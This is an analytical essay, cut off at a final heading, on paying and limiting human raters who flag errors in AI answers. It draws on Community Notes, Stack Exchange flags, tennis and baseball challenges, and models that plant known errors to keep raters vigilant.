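One study compared Community Notes ratings before and after 1 October 2022, a date shortly after X introduced Rating Impact. The algorithm sorts contributors into a larger and a smaller viewpoint group. The smaller group's share fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its remaining members moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes.

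These changes could mean that contributors hid their opinions to protect their scores, or that they became less partisan, which X would consider a success. Elon Musk took over the company that October, and X began showing notes to the public in November, so the scores were not the only thing that changed.

The fall in notes on controversial topics is easier to connect with the incentives. In R Street Institute's data, 5.7% of human-written notes on politics reached Helpful status, compared with 11.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment, so a writer who wants to keep a high daily limit does better to write about celebrities. Bug bounty hunters who have to maintain an accuracy threshold are also tempted to play safe, but they do so by choosing findings that are easy to prove rather than ones that are unlikely to divide people.

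### Agreement in place of proof

Adjudicators on Community Notes decide whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true. *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a filter that blocks notes whose support comes mainly from one side. Such a note may remain undecided even with dozens of mostly favourable ratings. About 7,000 of the AI notes without a verdict, less than a third, were undecided because they had received too little attention, which implies that the filter had stopped the rest.

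Contributors also reject notes that they accept as accurate. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines notes on posts whose truth users had queried. Among the "Not Helpful" ratings of notes that called a post misleading, 54.3% gave the reason "note not needed" and 29.4% gave "incorrect". Some of these rejections are justified. For example, R Street Institute describes AI notes that correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but did not reflect that the post was a joke.

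Other notes probably fail because the truth is hard to establish. According to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), when a claim is harder to check, raters are more likely to say that the note about it misses key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect. The effect is small, but it suggests that a writer who flags a difficult error risks having a sound objection rejected as incomplete.

A hostile group can exploit the need for agreement. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* fed invented ratings into X's published algorithm and found that a small fraction of bad raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. These simulations don't show how often this happens in practice.

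In return, X gets some protection against false corrections. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 COVID-19 notes accurate. In the flagging threshold, the rule seems to keep *w*, the chance of upholding a false flag, low, but it also lowers *u*, the chance of upholding a true one. That may suit a platform that wants readers of all political views to trust its corrections, but it works badly for a one-objection rule because only one rater may have noticed the error.

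If a rater flags a drug dose in an AI answer as wrong, the organiser should have an adjudicator check the source, whatever other raters think. Agreement among raters with different viewpoints is more useful for complaints that nobody can prove, such as political slant. In either case, the adjudicator should record separately whether the flag is correct and whether the error matters. A rater who correctly reports a trivial error may not deserve a bonus, but shouldn't lose standing as if the flag were wrong.

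Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a different way to decide whose ratings to trust. Their method predicts each rating from the rater's usual generosity and viewpoint and the note's qualities, then gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to the predictions. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can therefore keep their influence. The method predicted later ratings better than X's algorithm did. But raters can be consistently wrong, so an organiser who has correct answers for even a few items should use those instead.

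### Whether an undecided flag counts against its author

X treats undecided notes differently depending on who wrote them. Consider someone with 100 flags, of which 10 succeeded, 4 failed and 86 are undecided, including 36 that received at least ten ratings. Leaving aside X's subtraction for failed notes, the person's success rate could be any of these:

| Treatment of undecided flags | Success rate | Where it applies |
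|---|---|---|
| Count all of them | 10% | Human writers' daily limit |
| Count those with at least ten ratings | 20% | AI writers' quota |
| Leave all of them out | 71% | R Street Institute's comparison of writers |

If all undecided flags count, people lose standing because adjudicators are busy, and they have a reason to flag only outputs that many adjudicators will see. If none count, someone can submit any number of weak flags without penalty, as long as most never get a ruling. The middle rule is the fairest of the three because it holds writers responsible only for notes that had a reasonable chance of getting a ruling.

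X's rule for suspending writers effectively counts undecided notes in the writer's favour. With 4.1% of notes becoming Not Helpful, an average human writer has less than a one in 1,000 chance of having three such notes among their latest five. If every note reached a verdict in the same proportions as now, about 32% would be Not Helpful and the chance would be 18%. An organiser who copied the rule but reached a verdict on every flag would suspend a much larger share of people than X does.

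Writers can reduce the backlog by withdrawing notes that are unlikely to succeed. Miller and colleagues describe the Community Writer, an AI system run by X's own team that monitors early ratings and deletes such notes. They report that it produced 52% of Helpful notes while using 22% of ratings.

X users who suspect a problem but don't want to write a note can also ask contributors to look at the post, as long as they have a verified phone number. X starts them at five requests a day, raises the limit if their requests lead to Helpful notes, and lowers it if others don't think the posts need a note. This resembles the tentative flag suggested earlier, but with a quota instead of a smaller bonus.

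An organiser who hires adjudicators can avoid most undecided flags by assigning someone to each. If there are too many flags, the organiser could rule on a random fifth of them and multiply the payments by five, so that a $4 bonus becomes $20 and a $1 deduction becomes $5. Raters would earn the same on average, but their pay would depend more on luck, and the answers behind the other four-fifths of the flags would still have no settled label. On X, readers can't tell a post with an undecided note from one that nobody has questioned. An organiser should instead hold back an answer with an undecided flag, or at least mark it as disputed.

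### Stack Exchange's allowance and bans

Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, can flag posts that are spam, abusive, duplicates or otherwise in need of attention. A moderator usually decides whether a flag is right. In 2011, Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers, was receiving more than 10,000 questions and answers a day, too many for moderators to read. It let anyone with at least 15 reputation points flag posts, and it redesigned the flagging form because the old one seemed intimidating.

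Stack Exchange users can raise ten flags a day by default, and the limit rises with their reputation and number of helpful flags, according to a user's question listed in *Questions tagged [flagging]*. Past success also earns a larger quota on X, but weak flags on Stack Exchange carry a separate penalty.

In its help page for Stack Internal, the version it sells to organisations, Stack Overflow explains how people can temporarily lose the right to flag. People who have a few flags declined may see a warning that sends them to their flag history. If they raised ten or more flags in the past seven days and moderators declined at least a quarter, they can't flag for up to seven days. The company says it hopes they will use the time to review their mistakes.

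Regular flaggers need more than 75% of their flags accepted to avoid a ban, a stricter standard than Bugcrowd's 50%. This is reasonable for spam and duplicates, which people can usually recognise at a glance, but it would be too strict for subtle errors in AI answers, where even a careful rater may be right only half the time.

Luck also matters at the minimum of ten flags, where three declined ones bring a ban. Someone whose flags succeed 90% of the time has a 7% chance of being banned at that point. With 40 flags in the week, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Someone who raises only nine flags a week can have all of them declined every week and never be banned. An organiser could prevent this by looking at each person's last 20 flags, however long they took to raise.

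According to Stack Overflow's guide for its enterprise version, moderators can mark a flag as helpful if it has merit, even if they take no further action. When they decline a flag, they select a reason and can add a comment. A user who flags a post on Stack Exchange can learn from the moderator who made the decision, while a contributor on X sees only the reasons that various raters ticked, which may contradict one another.

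## Limited challenges in tennis and baseball

X and Stack Exchange give people with good records a larger daily allowance of notes or flags. Professional tennis and baseball start everyone with the same small allowance of challenges, which shrinks only when a challenge fails. A player who challenges an official's call is in effect raising a flag, which a camera system then adjudicates.

### The rules

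From 2006, major tennis tournaments let players challenge the umpire's call on whether a ball landed inside the lines. The Hawk-Eye camera system then calculated where the ball had landed. *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) describes the rules of the first three seasons. Most tournaments gave each player two challenges per set. A successful challenge reversed the call, and only failed challenges counted against the allowance. The allowance reset at the start of every set, and each player got one more challenge if the set went to a tiebreak, the deciding game played at 6–6. The standard allowance was later three failed challenges per set, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Scientific Study Advises Tennis Players to Protest More "Out" Calls*. Many tournaments have since switched to electronic systems that call every ball,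 so players there no longer challenge line calls.

Major League Baseball adopted a similar rule in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Under the rules that MLB (2025) announced, each team starts a game with two challenges to these calls and keeps those that succeed. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge, and they must do so immediately and without help. A team with no challenges left at the start of an extra inning gets one.

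HackerOne's trial reports work in much the same way, since a valid report restores the hunter's allowance.

### The price of a failed challenge

A failed challenge leaves the score unchanged but uses up one of the player's limited challenges. A player who runs out cannot contest a more important call that the umpire gets wrong later.

Let *q* be the chance that a challenge succeeds, *g* the gain from reversing the call, and *v* the value of the challenge that the player loses by failing. Challenging pays on average when

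*qg* > (1 − *q*)*v*,

which rearranges to

*q* > *v* / (*g* + *v*).

This is the flagging threshold with the lost challenge in place of the deduction and no cost for a demonstration. An organiser sets a deduction in advance, but *v* depends on the play still to come and falls as the set or game runs out. On the last point of a set it is zero, so a player with a challenge left should use it on any call that might be wrong.

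The table shows the decision facing a tennis player with one challenge left, using averages from Abramitzky and colleagues. "Early" means that neither player has won more than three games in the set. The gain is how much the point changes the player's chance of winning the match. About 2.1% of points end in a close call, and 38% of challenges succeed. The calculation also assumes that a later successful challenge would be worth 6.1 percentage points.

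| | Early in the set | Late in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from reversing the call (*g*) | 4.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Tennis points still to play in the set | 43 | 14 |
| Chance of another close call in the set | 60% | 25% |
| Value of the last challenge (*v*) | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Lowest chance of success worth a challenge | 25% | 9% |

A player who thinks there is a 15% chance that the umpire was wrong should challenge late in the set but not early. The table's values of *v* are somewhat too high, because some of the later close calls will go against the opponent.

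Baseball players have about a second to decide, and Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, offers them a simpler formula. Its *ABS Metrics Documentation* sets *v* at 0.2 runs for every challenge. A player needs to be 40% sure if reversing the call is worth 0.3 runs, and 80% sure if it is worth only 0.05 runs. The formula doesn't account for how much of the game remains or how many challenges the team has left.

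Those details can change the answer a lot. *All The Small Things*, in the newsletter letters2aj, cites estimates by the website TapToChallenge for one decision in a fifth inning, when the team still had both challenges. A failed challenge would have lowered the team's chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points, while a successful one would have raised it by about 21. A 1% chance of success was therefore enough to justify a challenge.

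### How tennis players used their challenges

Abramitzky and colleagues collected umpires' records of 2,784 challenges from 35 men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008. In matches with at least one challenge, players challenged 2.6% of points. Of the 2,008 challenges that the researchers could analyse fully, 38% succeeded.

The records didn't cover calls that players had let go, so the researchers used success rates to infer how sure players had to be before they challenged. Players who challenge only when they are nearly certain should succeed more often. Success rates fell when more was at stake. Players won 56% of their challenges when one player led a game 40–0, and 33% when the game was level at 40–40. They won 39% in ordinary games and 27% in tiebreaks. Among points of similar importance, success rates were 5 to 15 percentage points higher when players had one challenge left than when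 they had two.

These patterns fit the theory, but players may also see less clearly when they are tired or under pressure. Abramitzky and colleagues have to assume this doesn't happen.

They then built a model of a match, worked backwards from the final point to find the best policy, and compared it with what players did. Players' actual challenges raised their chance of winning a match by about 1.55 percentage points, which was 97% of the gain the best policy would have given. Players who challenged just as often, but without favouring important points, would have got about 75% of that best-policy gain.

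The 97% figure depends on how often a player would succeed by challenging every close call. The researchers estimated this at 29.5% from only 37 challenges, all made at the very end of a set, when players had no reason to save one. If the true rate were 25%, players would have captured 89% of the benefit, and at 35% they would have captured nearly all of it.

Players challenged too little under every assumption the researchers tried. Challenging every close call until the allowance ran out would have worked quite well, which suggests that a saved challenge was worth little. The researchers suspect that players also worried about looking foolish or unsporting, since commentators mock bad challenges. They point out that a high success rate may just mean that a player challenges only obvious mistakes.

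### Baseball's trial and first season

MLB tested its system in 288 spring-training games in 2025 before using it in every game in 2026. The figures for the 2026 regular season come from KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*.

| | 2025 trial | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges per game | 4.1 | 4.35 |
| Successful challenges | 52% | 54% |
| Catchers' success rate | 56% | 59% |
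| Batters' success rate | 50% | 49% |
| Pitchers' success rate | 41% | 40% |
| Success rate in innings 1–3 | 60% | 61% |
| Success rate in the ninth inning | 46% | 40% |

Catchers have the best view because they crouch directly behind the plate. Pitchers stand much farther away and are often still moving when the ball arrives. Pitchers made only 2% of the challenges up to mid-June, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

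Unlike the tennis records, baseball's data show how often players challenge as well as how often they succeed. In 2026, teams made an average of 1,005 challenges in each of the first three innings and 1,366 in the ninth, even though many games end before the home team bats in the ninth. Players challenged more often in the ninth and succeeded less often, so they had probably lowered their threshold for challenging. Poorer eyesight late in a game would explain the lower success rate but not the additional challenges.

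In the trial, players challenged 2.8% of the umpire's ball and strike calls in the first three innings and 2.4% in the ninth. MLB attributes the higher early rate to experienced players appearing mostly in the early innings. Spring-training games also don't count towards the season, so players had less reason to save challenges for the end.

Even in the trial, players challenged more often when more was at stake. They challenged 1.9% of calls on the first pitch to a batter and succeeded 57% of the time. On a full count (three balls and two strikes), when the next call ends the batter's turn, they challenged 6.9% of calls and succeeded 44% of the time. In the 2026 season, Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, told his players that "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have", where leverage means how much a situation can affect the game.

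Players also became less selective when they had challenges to spare near the end. The next table combines Baseball Reference's figures for the season up to mid-June.

| | Success rate with two challenges left | Success rate with one left |
|---|---|---|
| Innings 1–7 | 57% (2,600 challenges) | 58% (611 challenges) |
| Innings 8–9 | 40% (612 challenges) | 49% (545 challenges) |

Players with a spare challenge are bolder only in the last two innings, although in theory they should be a little bolder throughout the game. Teams with both challenges left may differ in other ways from teams that have already failed once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spare challenge. The extra-innings rule also encourages teams to use their last challenge by the end of the ninth inning, because they start the tenth with one whether they used it or saved it.

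In the playoffs, teams challenged more often than in the regular season, as the higher stakes would suggest, but batters also succeeded more often, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). Batters may have improved with practice, or the better teams may have had batters who judged the strike zone better.

### Wrong calls that players let pass

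Some wrong calls stand because players save their challenges. Baseball Savant's *abs challenges* adds up the value of every wrong call made against a player while his team still had a challenge. In the 2026 season, the average catcher recovered 40% of that value. The figures don't show whether catchers missed the remaining errors, weren't sure enough to challenge them or chose to save the challenge.

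Letting minor errors go can be the right choice. FanGraphs' *An Early, Nerdy Look At The Challenge System* points out that 20 successful challenges in unimportant situations may help a team less than a single success on a full count with a runner on third base.

Some players challenge so rarely that saving challenges for later can't explain it. Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?* reports that men at one Australian Open made fewer than 1.5 challenges per set, and about a third succeeded. They therefore averaged about one failed challenge per set, when the rules allowed three. The University of Sussex (2008) reports that one top-ten tennis player made seven challenges in 15 tournaments, while another made 52. In baseball, Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times in 2026 without challenging a call, though he said he would consider it in the World Series. Raters may also hold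 back from flagging errors even when they are far from reaching their quota.

Limiting challenges also steers them towards calls that are easier to overturn. A study of Wimbledon matches in 2007 found that officials wrongly called balls "out" more often than they wrongly called them "in". David Whitney, a psychologist who worked on the study, advised players to mainly challenge "out" calls. This works in tennis, where either kind of mistake loses a player the point, but raters who favour easily proved errors may leave more harmful ones unflagged.

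Baseball has a further problem because teammates share an allowance of challenges. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* describes batters who challenge out of frustration, which may use up a challenge that a teammate needs later. Associated Press' *The Tigers, led by catcher Dillon Dingler, have been baseball's best* (2026) reports that in March a Washington batter tried to challenge a call after his team had lost both challenges. If a panel of raters shared an allowance, one careless rater could use it up, so each rater should have their own.

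### What is different for raters

A challenge in baseball adds about 14 seconds to the game, and the ruling is nearly always right. Hawk-Eye's average error in tennis was 3.6 millimetres. ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) counted about a dozen baseball challenges in which the pitch was closer to the edge of the strike zone than the system's stated margin of error. Rulings on AI answers take longer and are wrong more often, so a rater may wait days to learn how much of the quota is left and may lose part of it for a correct flag.

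A baseball player challenges a call by tapping his helmet, but a rater has to demonstrate the error. If that takes $3 worth of effort and the bonus is $4, a rater already needs to be 75% confident of success for a flag to be worthwhile. Losing an allowance worth $1.50 on a failed flag raises that threshold only to 82%. Quotas are more useful when demonstrations are quick to write or easy to fake.

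Players in both sports can see how much a call matters, and they gain more from reversing an important one. A rater on a flat bonus earns the same for a trivial error as for a dangerous one, so will save the quota for the errors that are most certain rather than most important. Suppose a demonstration costs 50 cents and keeping the allowance is worth $3. With a $4 bonus, a rater needs to be 50% sure to flag an error, and so won't flag a drug dose that is 40% likely to be wrong. If the bonus for dangerous errors were $20, a 15% chance would be enough.

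Tennis players know the score and can roughly judge how many close calls remain in a set, but a rater doesn't know how many errors are still to come. Suppose a rater is allowed one more rejected flag and has 40 answers left to check. If each answer has a 2% chance of making the rater suspect an error, there is a 55% chance of at least one more suspicion. At 10%, another is almost certain. If a typical suspicion is worth $1.50, the right threshold for flagging now is 28% in the first case and 36% in the second.

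An organiser can remove most of this guesswork by letting raters wait until the end of a batch to decide what to flag. Players have to challenge at once, but raters could note their suspicions as they work, then start with the flags most likely to succeed and stop when their quota runs out or the next flag isn't worth writing up.

MLB wanted to correct important mistakes without replacing the umpire or slowing the game, and it can accept many small errors. But in a rating scheme, any error a rater leaves unflagged may end up in an approved answer. A tight quota therefore makes sense only if adjudicators' time is scarce enough to justify missing some errors.

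### Capping all flags or only rejected ones

If a quota covers all flags, a rater may have to leave an error unreported despite being sure of it. Suppose a rater has one flag left and is sure of a minor error. Flagging it is worth $3.50 after the cost of the demonstration. The rater also expects to find a dangerous error later, with a 30% chance of earning a $20 bonus. Saving the flag for that error is worth $5.50, so the rater does not report the minor one. If only rejected flags count against the quota, as in tennis and baseball, the rater can report the minor error and still have the flag for later.

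A cap on rejected flags also lets accurate raters raise far more flags. If a share *a* of a rater's flags succeed and *k* rejections are allowed, the rater can raise *k* / (1 − *a*) flags on average before running out. The table assumes a limit of five rejections and raters who always have another suspected error to flag.

| Share of flags that succeed | Upheld flags under a cap of five flags | Upheld flags under a cap of five rejections | Total flags under a cap of five rejections |
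|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 45 | 50 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.25 | 6.25 |

The careless rater gets hardly any more flags under the second rule, while the accurate one gets ten times as many. The organiser can also limit the time adjudicators spend on rejected flags. With 100 raters, five rejections each and two minutes per ruling, the limit is about 17 hours, or $500 at $30 an hour.

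A cap on all flags makes the total workload and the bonus budget predictable, which may matter more to an organiser with only one adjudicator. MiroMind's limit of five paid errors a month goes further and reverses the rule used in sport, because only successful reports use up the allowance.

A cap on rejected flags doesn't limit how many trivial but real errors raters can report, so the organiser has to define which errors are serious enough to count. The cap also relies on accurate rulings. If adjudicators reject 20% of correct flags, a rater who is always right will reach a cap of five rejections after an average of 25 flags.

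Under either cap, raters have a reason to use what remains of their quota before it resets, as baseball players do in the ninth inning. In the earlier example of a cap on rejected flags, an allowance worth $1.50 raised the threshold from 12.5% to 36%. On the last answer of the month the allowance is worth nothing, so the threshold drops back to 12.5%. Adjudicators could therefore receive many weak flags in the final days of the month. Counting rejections over each rater's last 100 answers would avoid this, because the allowance would never expire all at once.

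A rater who has used up the quota can't flag even the most dangerous answer. Baseball gives a team with no challenges left a new one in each extra inning, so that it can still contest a call when the game is close to being decided. An organiser could similarly reserve one extra flag for errors that might cause serious harm.

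## Planted errors when real errors are rare

Quotas and deductions stop raters from flagging too much. But as AI systems improve, a rater may check hundreds of answers without finding anything to flag.

Suppose a rater catches 60% of errors when they search, has 90% of their flags upheld and spends 50 cents' worth of effort demonstrating each error. With a $4 bonus for each upheld flag and a $1 deduction for each rejected one, a flag is worth $3 on average after subtracting the effort. If 5% of answers contain an error, a search leads to a flag 3% of the time, so it is worth 9 cents, or about 22 seconds of work at $15 an hour. If only 0.5% of answers contain an error, a search is worth 0.9 cents, or about two seconds of work, so the rater loses almost nothing by approving answers without searching.

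### Why raters stop searching

A small improvement in the AI can make raters stop searching for errors altogether. If a search takes 20 seconds, or 8.3 cents' worth of time, it is worth doing when 5% of answers are wrong but not when 4.5% are. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a model of workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. Slight changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can move the worker abruptly from one option to another.

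Effort can also lead people to accept an AI's answer when their own would be better. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person accepts the AI's answer if its chance of being right is at least

*P* − λ / (γ + β),

where *P* is the person's own chance of being right, λ is the cost of working out the answer, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If the reward is 6 cents, there is no penalty and the work costs 0.6 cents, someone who would be right 80% of the time accepts answers from an AI that is right only 70% of the time.

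Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, also models workers who put in less effort as the AI becomes more accurate. In the accompanying experiment, 181 professional recruiters judged the maths ability of 44 job applicants, and those with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none (Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in Collins, *Human-AI collaboration*, 2024).

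Raters may lose skill as well as motivation. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn by working through the AI's failures and forget when the AI handles cases without them. If one failure teaches a person as much as they forget over 100 cases left to the AI, they have to work on 17% of cases to keep their skill when the AI fails 5% of the time, and 67% when it fails 0.5% of the time.

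### The contracting paradox

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called the payment problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. A company might then sensibly delay a better system, do without human checks and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged.

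*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, an AI gives a wrong answer with probability *p*. A worker chooses how much effort to spend checking the answer, and is more likely to catch and correct an error with more effort. The organiser can't see the effort and pays according to whether the final answers are right. Payments can't be negative.

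If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers and the worker is risk-neutral, the average payment must be at least *C*/*p*, where *p* is the error rate and *C* is a constant that depends on the effort required. Halving the error rate doubles this minimum. The result also covers random spot checks, which also pay only for right answers.

Yin and colleagues illustrate their model with a worker who catches a share *e* of the AI's errors at an effort cost of *e*²/2. Measured in dollars, catching 60% of errors costs the worker 18 cents per answer. If the organiser pays *R* for each right final answer and the AI's error rate is *p*, the worker chooses *e* = *pR*, so a 60% catch rate requires *R* = 0.6/*p*. At a 5% error rate, *R* is $12. The worker would collect the $12 for 95% of answers without checking anything, so nearly all the money would go to answers the AI had already got right.

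If the organiser pays only when the worker corrects an AI error, the worker still needs a $12 bonus to catch 60% of errors, but earns it on only 3% of answers.

| AI error rate | Payment per right answer, or bonus per corrected error | Average cost per answer if every right answer earns it | Average cost per answer if only corrected errors earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12 | $11.76 | $0.36 |
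| 0.5% | $120 | $119.76 | $0.36 |

The theorem doesn't apply to the last column. Yin and colleagues let payment depend only on whether the final answer is right, so a worker earns the same for correcting an error as for an answer that was right all along. A bonus for demonstrated errors distinguishes the two cases because it pays nothing when the AI was right.

The theorem also assumes that payments are never negative. An organiser who could fine workers $120 for each error they missed would get the same effort at a 0.5% error rate, and the fines would average only 24 cents per answer. But each missed error would cost a worker eight hours' pay at $15 an hour.

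### How far the impossibility result extends

Yin and colleagues also consider more complicated payments, such as a bonus that depends on accuracy over many answers. For a risk-neutral worker, they show that average pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/*p*) as the error rate *p* falls. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, this lower bound rises by 77%, while pay proportional to 1/*p* rises tenfold.

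The proof requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate. If the organiser knows the current rate, they can choose a rule to suit it, and the cost need not grow without limit. In the example with a 0.5% error rate, the organiser could group answers into batches of 200 and pay $179 for each batch that has no errors left after the worker checks it. The worker would again do best by catching 60% of errors, and the organiser would pay an average of about 60 cents per answer.

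This scheme would be unpleasant in practice. The organiser would have to work out the right answer to all 200 questions, which is the job the rater was hired to do. A rater who caught 60% of errors would lose the whole payment a third of the time, while one who checked nothing would still collect it 37% of the time.

### Raising the bonus for rare errors

The illustration above leaves out the effort of demonstrating an error and the chance that the adjudicator rejects the flag. The table includes both, using the rater from the start of this section. The figures are this reference's own calculations, and the value of a search is given before subtracting the rater's time.

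| Error rate | Bonus | Deduction | Flagging threshold | Value of a search | Average pay per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 | $1 | 30% | $0.09 | $0.11 |
| 0.5% | $4 | $1 | 30% | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 0.5% | $34 | $1 | 4% | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| 0.5% | $35.50 | $14.50 | 30% | $0.09 | $0.09 |

When errors become ten times rarer, the organiser can restore the value of a search by raising the bonus to $34. Average pay stays at about 9 cents per answer because the rater rarely earns the bonus. But flagging now becomes profitable whenever the chance that adjudicators will uphold the flag exceeds 4%. If they uphold 5% of false flags, a rater can make 25 cents on average from each false flag.

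To keep the threshold at 30%, the organiser also has to raise the deduction, so that the bonus and deduction together grow in proportion to 1/*p*, from $5 to $50. The rater then loses almost an hour's pay for a single rejected flag, even if the adjudicator rejected it by mistake. Since only three searches in 1,000 lead to a flag, a diligent rater also has a 41% chance of finding nothing to flag in 300 answers.

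The contracting paradox returns when raters are risk-averse. If a rater values a bonus at its square root, as in the earlier example of risk aversion, an error that is ten times rarer needs a bonus 100 times as large, so the average cost per answer rises tenfold. Some of the luck averages out for raters who check thousands of answers a month, but less of it does when errors are rare, because they earn fewer bonuses.

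Even with risk-neutral raters, the organiser pays about $34 for each real error that raters catch and adjudicators uphold at the 0.5% rate, compared with about $4 at the 5% rate. No payment rule can remove this extra cost, because raters must search many more sound answers to find each error. If catching an error is worth only $5, the organiser should stop paying for searches at the 0.5% rate and accept the AI's mistakes.

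The organiser can avoid some of the searching if errors are concentrated in recognisable places. Wharton advises companies to prefer AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose 80% of the errors fall in one tenth of the answers, such as those with drug doses. If the overall error rate is 0.5%, the rate in that tenth is 4%, and a search there is worth 7 cents under the original $4 bonus and $1 deduction.

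### Bonuses for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose inserting known errors, which they call sentinels. For each task, with probability ρ, the organiser replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one and pays the worker a bonus *b* for correcting it. The worker doesn't know which tasks contain a planted error when deciding how hard to check.

For a risk-neutral worker, the effort condition is

ρ*b* × (extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort) = (cost of that extra effort).

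The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in this condition, so the bonus can stay the same however good the AI becomes. In the worked example, the worker catches a share ρ*b* of errors, so if the organiser plants errors in 10% of answers, a $6 bonus is enough for a 60% catch rate.

The average cost is 36 cents per answer, the same as with a bonus for real errors. For risk-neutral raters, planting therefore saves nothing on pay, and making the errors costs extra. The advantage is that raters earn small bonuses often instead of large ones rarely, so the deduction can also be small. Planting also lets raters check a less reliable AI without exposing users to the added errors.

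In a flagging scheme, the organiser would pay the same bonus for real and planted errors. With the original $4 and $1 terms, if 5% of the other answers are wrong, planting errors in 10% of answers raises the value of a search from 9 cents to about 26 cents. If only 0.5% are wrong, it raises the value from 0.9 cents to 19 cents. At that lower rate, planting errors in 4.5% of answers would be enough to bring the value back to 9 cents.

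If the organiser paid only for planted errors, as Yin and colleagues suggest, raters who recognised an error as real would have no financial reason to spend 50 cents' worth of effort demonstrating it. Extending the bonus to real errors adds only about one cent per answer at a 0.5% error rate.

Paying people to check, whatever they find, is a poor substitute. *When Thinking Pays Off* reports that a uniform bonus for classifying an image correctly without accepting the AI's answer encouraged people to chase the bonus at the expense of accuracy. Similarly, paying raters to open a source would give them a reason to open it but not to read it.

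### What the simulations show

Yin and colleagues tested their payment scheme on simulated workers, who followed the model's formulas for effort and error detection. One simulation used survey data on approval of American presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election, and the other used data on proteins. In each, the organiser had to estimate a statistic from AI predictions and a limited number of human labels.

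The method combined planted errors with a rule for choosing which answers to send to people. It reached the same precision as three alternatives for about 80% less money in the survey task and about 70% less in the protein task. It still did better than the alternatives in a further test on the survey data, where workers responded to the bonus only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the organiser had assumed.

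The savings depend heavily on the model. In the alternatives, the organiser paid workers enough to catch 80% of errors, and the model's central claim is that such effort becomes very expensive without planted errors. The goal was also to estimate averages, so the organiser could correct statistically for missed errors. Someone who needs the right label on each answer can't use that correction.

Planting more errors makes workers try harder but leaves them less time for real answers. Yin and colleagues derive the best share of planted errors for one version of their estimation problem. Their formula gives about 9% when base pay is 36 cents per answer, the bonus is $6 and making the errors costs almost nothing.

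### Making the errors realistic

An organiser can plant an error by altering an AI answer or by reusing an old answer in which someone has already caught a mistake. Yin and colleagues point out that altered answers are easy to produce in large numbers but may not resemble the AI's usual mistakes. Old mistakes are real but limited in number. They also include only errors that somebody caught, so raters will probably do better on them than on errors that everyone missed.

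Recchia and colleagues collected flawed solutions for their dataset in several ways. Experts wrote them for some science questions. In other cases, the researchers prompted language models to introduce errors, then had people review the results and sometimes rewrite them. They wanted errors serious enough to produce a wrong final answer, so an organiser who copied their approach would also need to plant smaller mistakes. An organiser can easily plant an omission by deleting a necessary caveat. Raters need practice with omissions if these tend to be as hard to notice as they were for the AI reviewers in Litvak's test.

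The size of a change matters too. A careful rater may reasonably accept a very slight change to a figure, while a large one may be obvious without any checking. Yin and colleagues note that a planted error can be easier to fix than a real one, provided that finding it takes the same work. For example, a rater can correct a misquoted figure in a moment after opening the source, but the error still rewards the rater for opening it.

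### Raters who learn to spot them

Planted errors lose their effect if raters can recognise them without checking. Suppose the organiser plants errors in 10% of answers, but raters can spot half of them from a change in writing style. Only about 5% of the answers that look normal then contain a planted error. With a real error rate of 0.5%, searching one of these answers is worth 10 cents to a rater instead of 19, and the organiser still pays bonuses for the obvious errors.

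Yin and colleagues show that workers keep making an effort as long as they think an ordinary answer might contain a planted error. When they simulated workers who underestimated that chance by a fifth, the method became somewhat less precise but still beat the alternatives. Workers stop making an effort on ordinary answers only if they can identify every planted error in advance.

Raters could also learn to recognise planted errors from how quickly the organiser rules on their flags. The organiser knows at once whether a flag on a planted error is right, but needs an adjudicator for any other flag. If bonuses for planted errors arrive within minutes and the rest take days, raters will soon know which kind they have found. The organiser can prevent this by announcing all rulings together.

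Reusing a planted error saves money but gives raters more chances to tell each other about it. A planted error costs $5 if an expert earning $30 an hour takes ten minutes to make it. Planting a new one in every tenth answer adds 50 cents per answer, more than twice the bonuses that raters would earn. Showing each one to 20 raters cuts the cost to 2.5 cents per answer, but the first rater to find it could tell the other 19.

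### An experiment with golden questions

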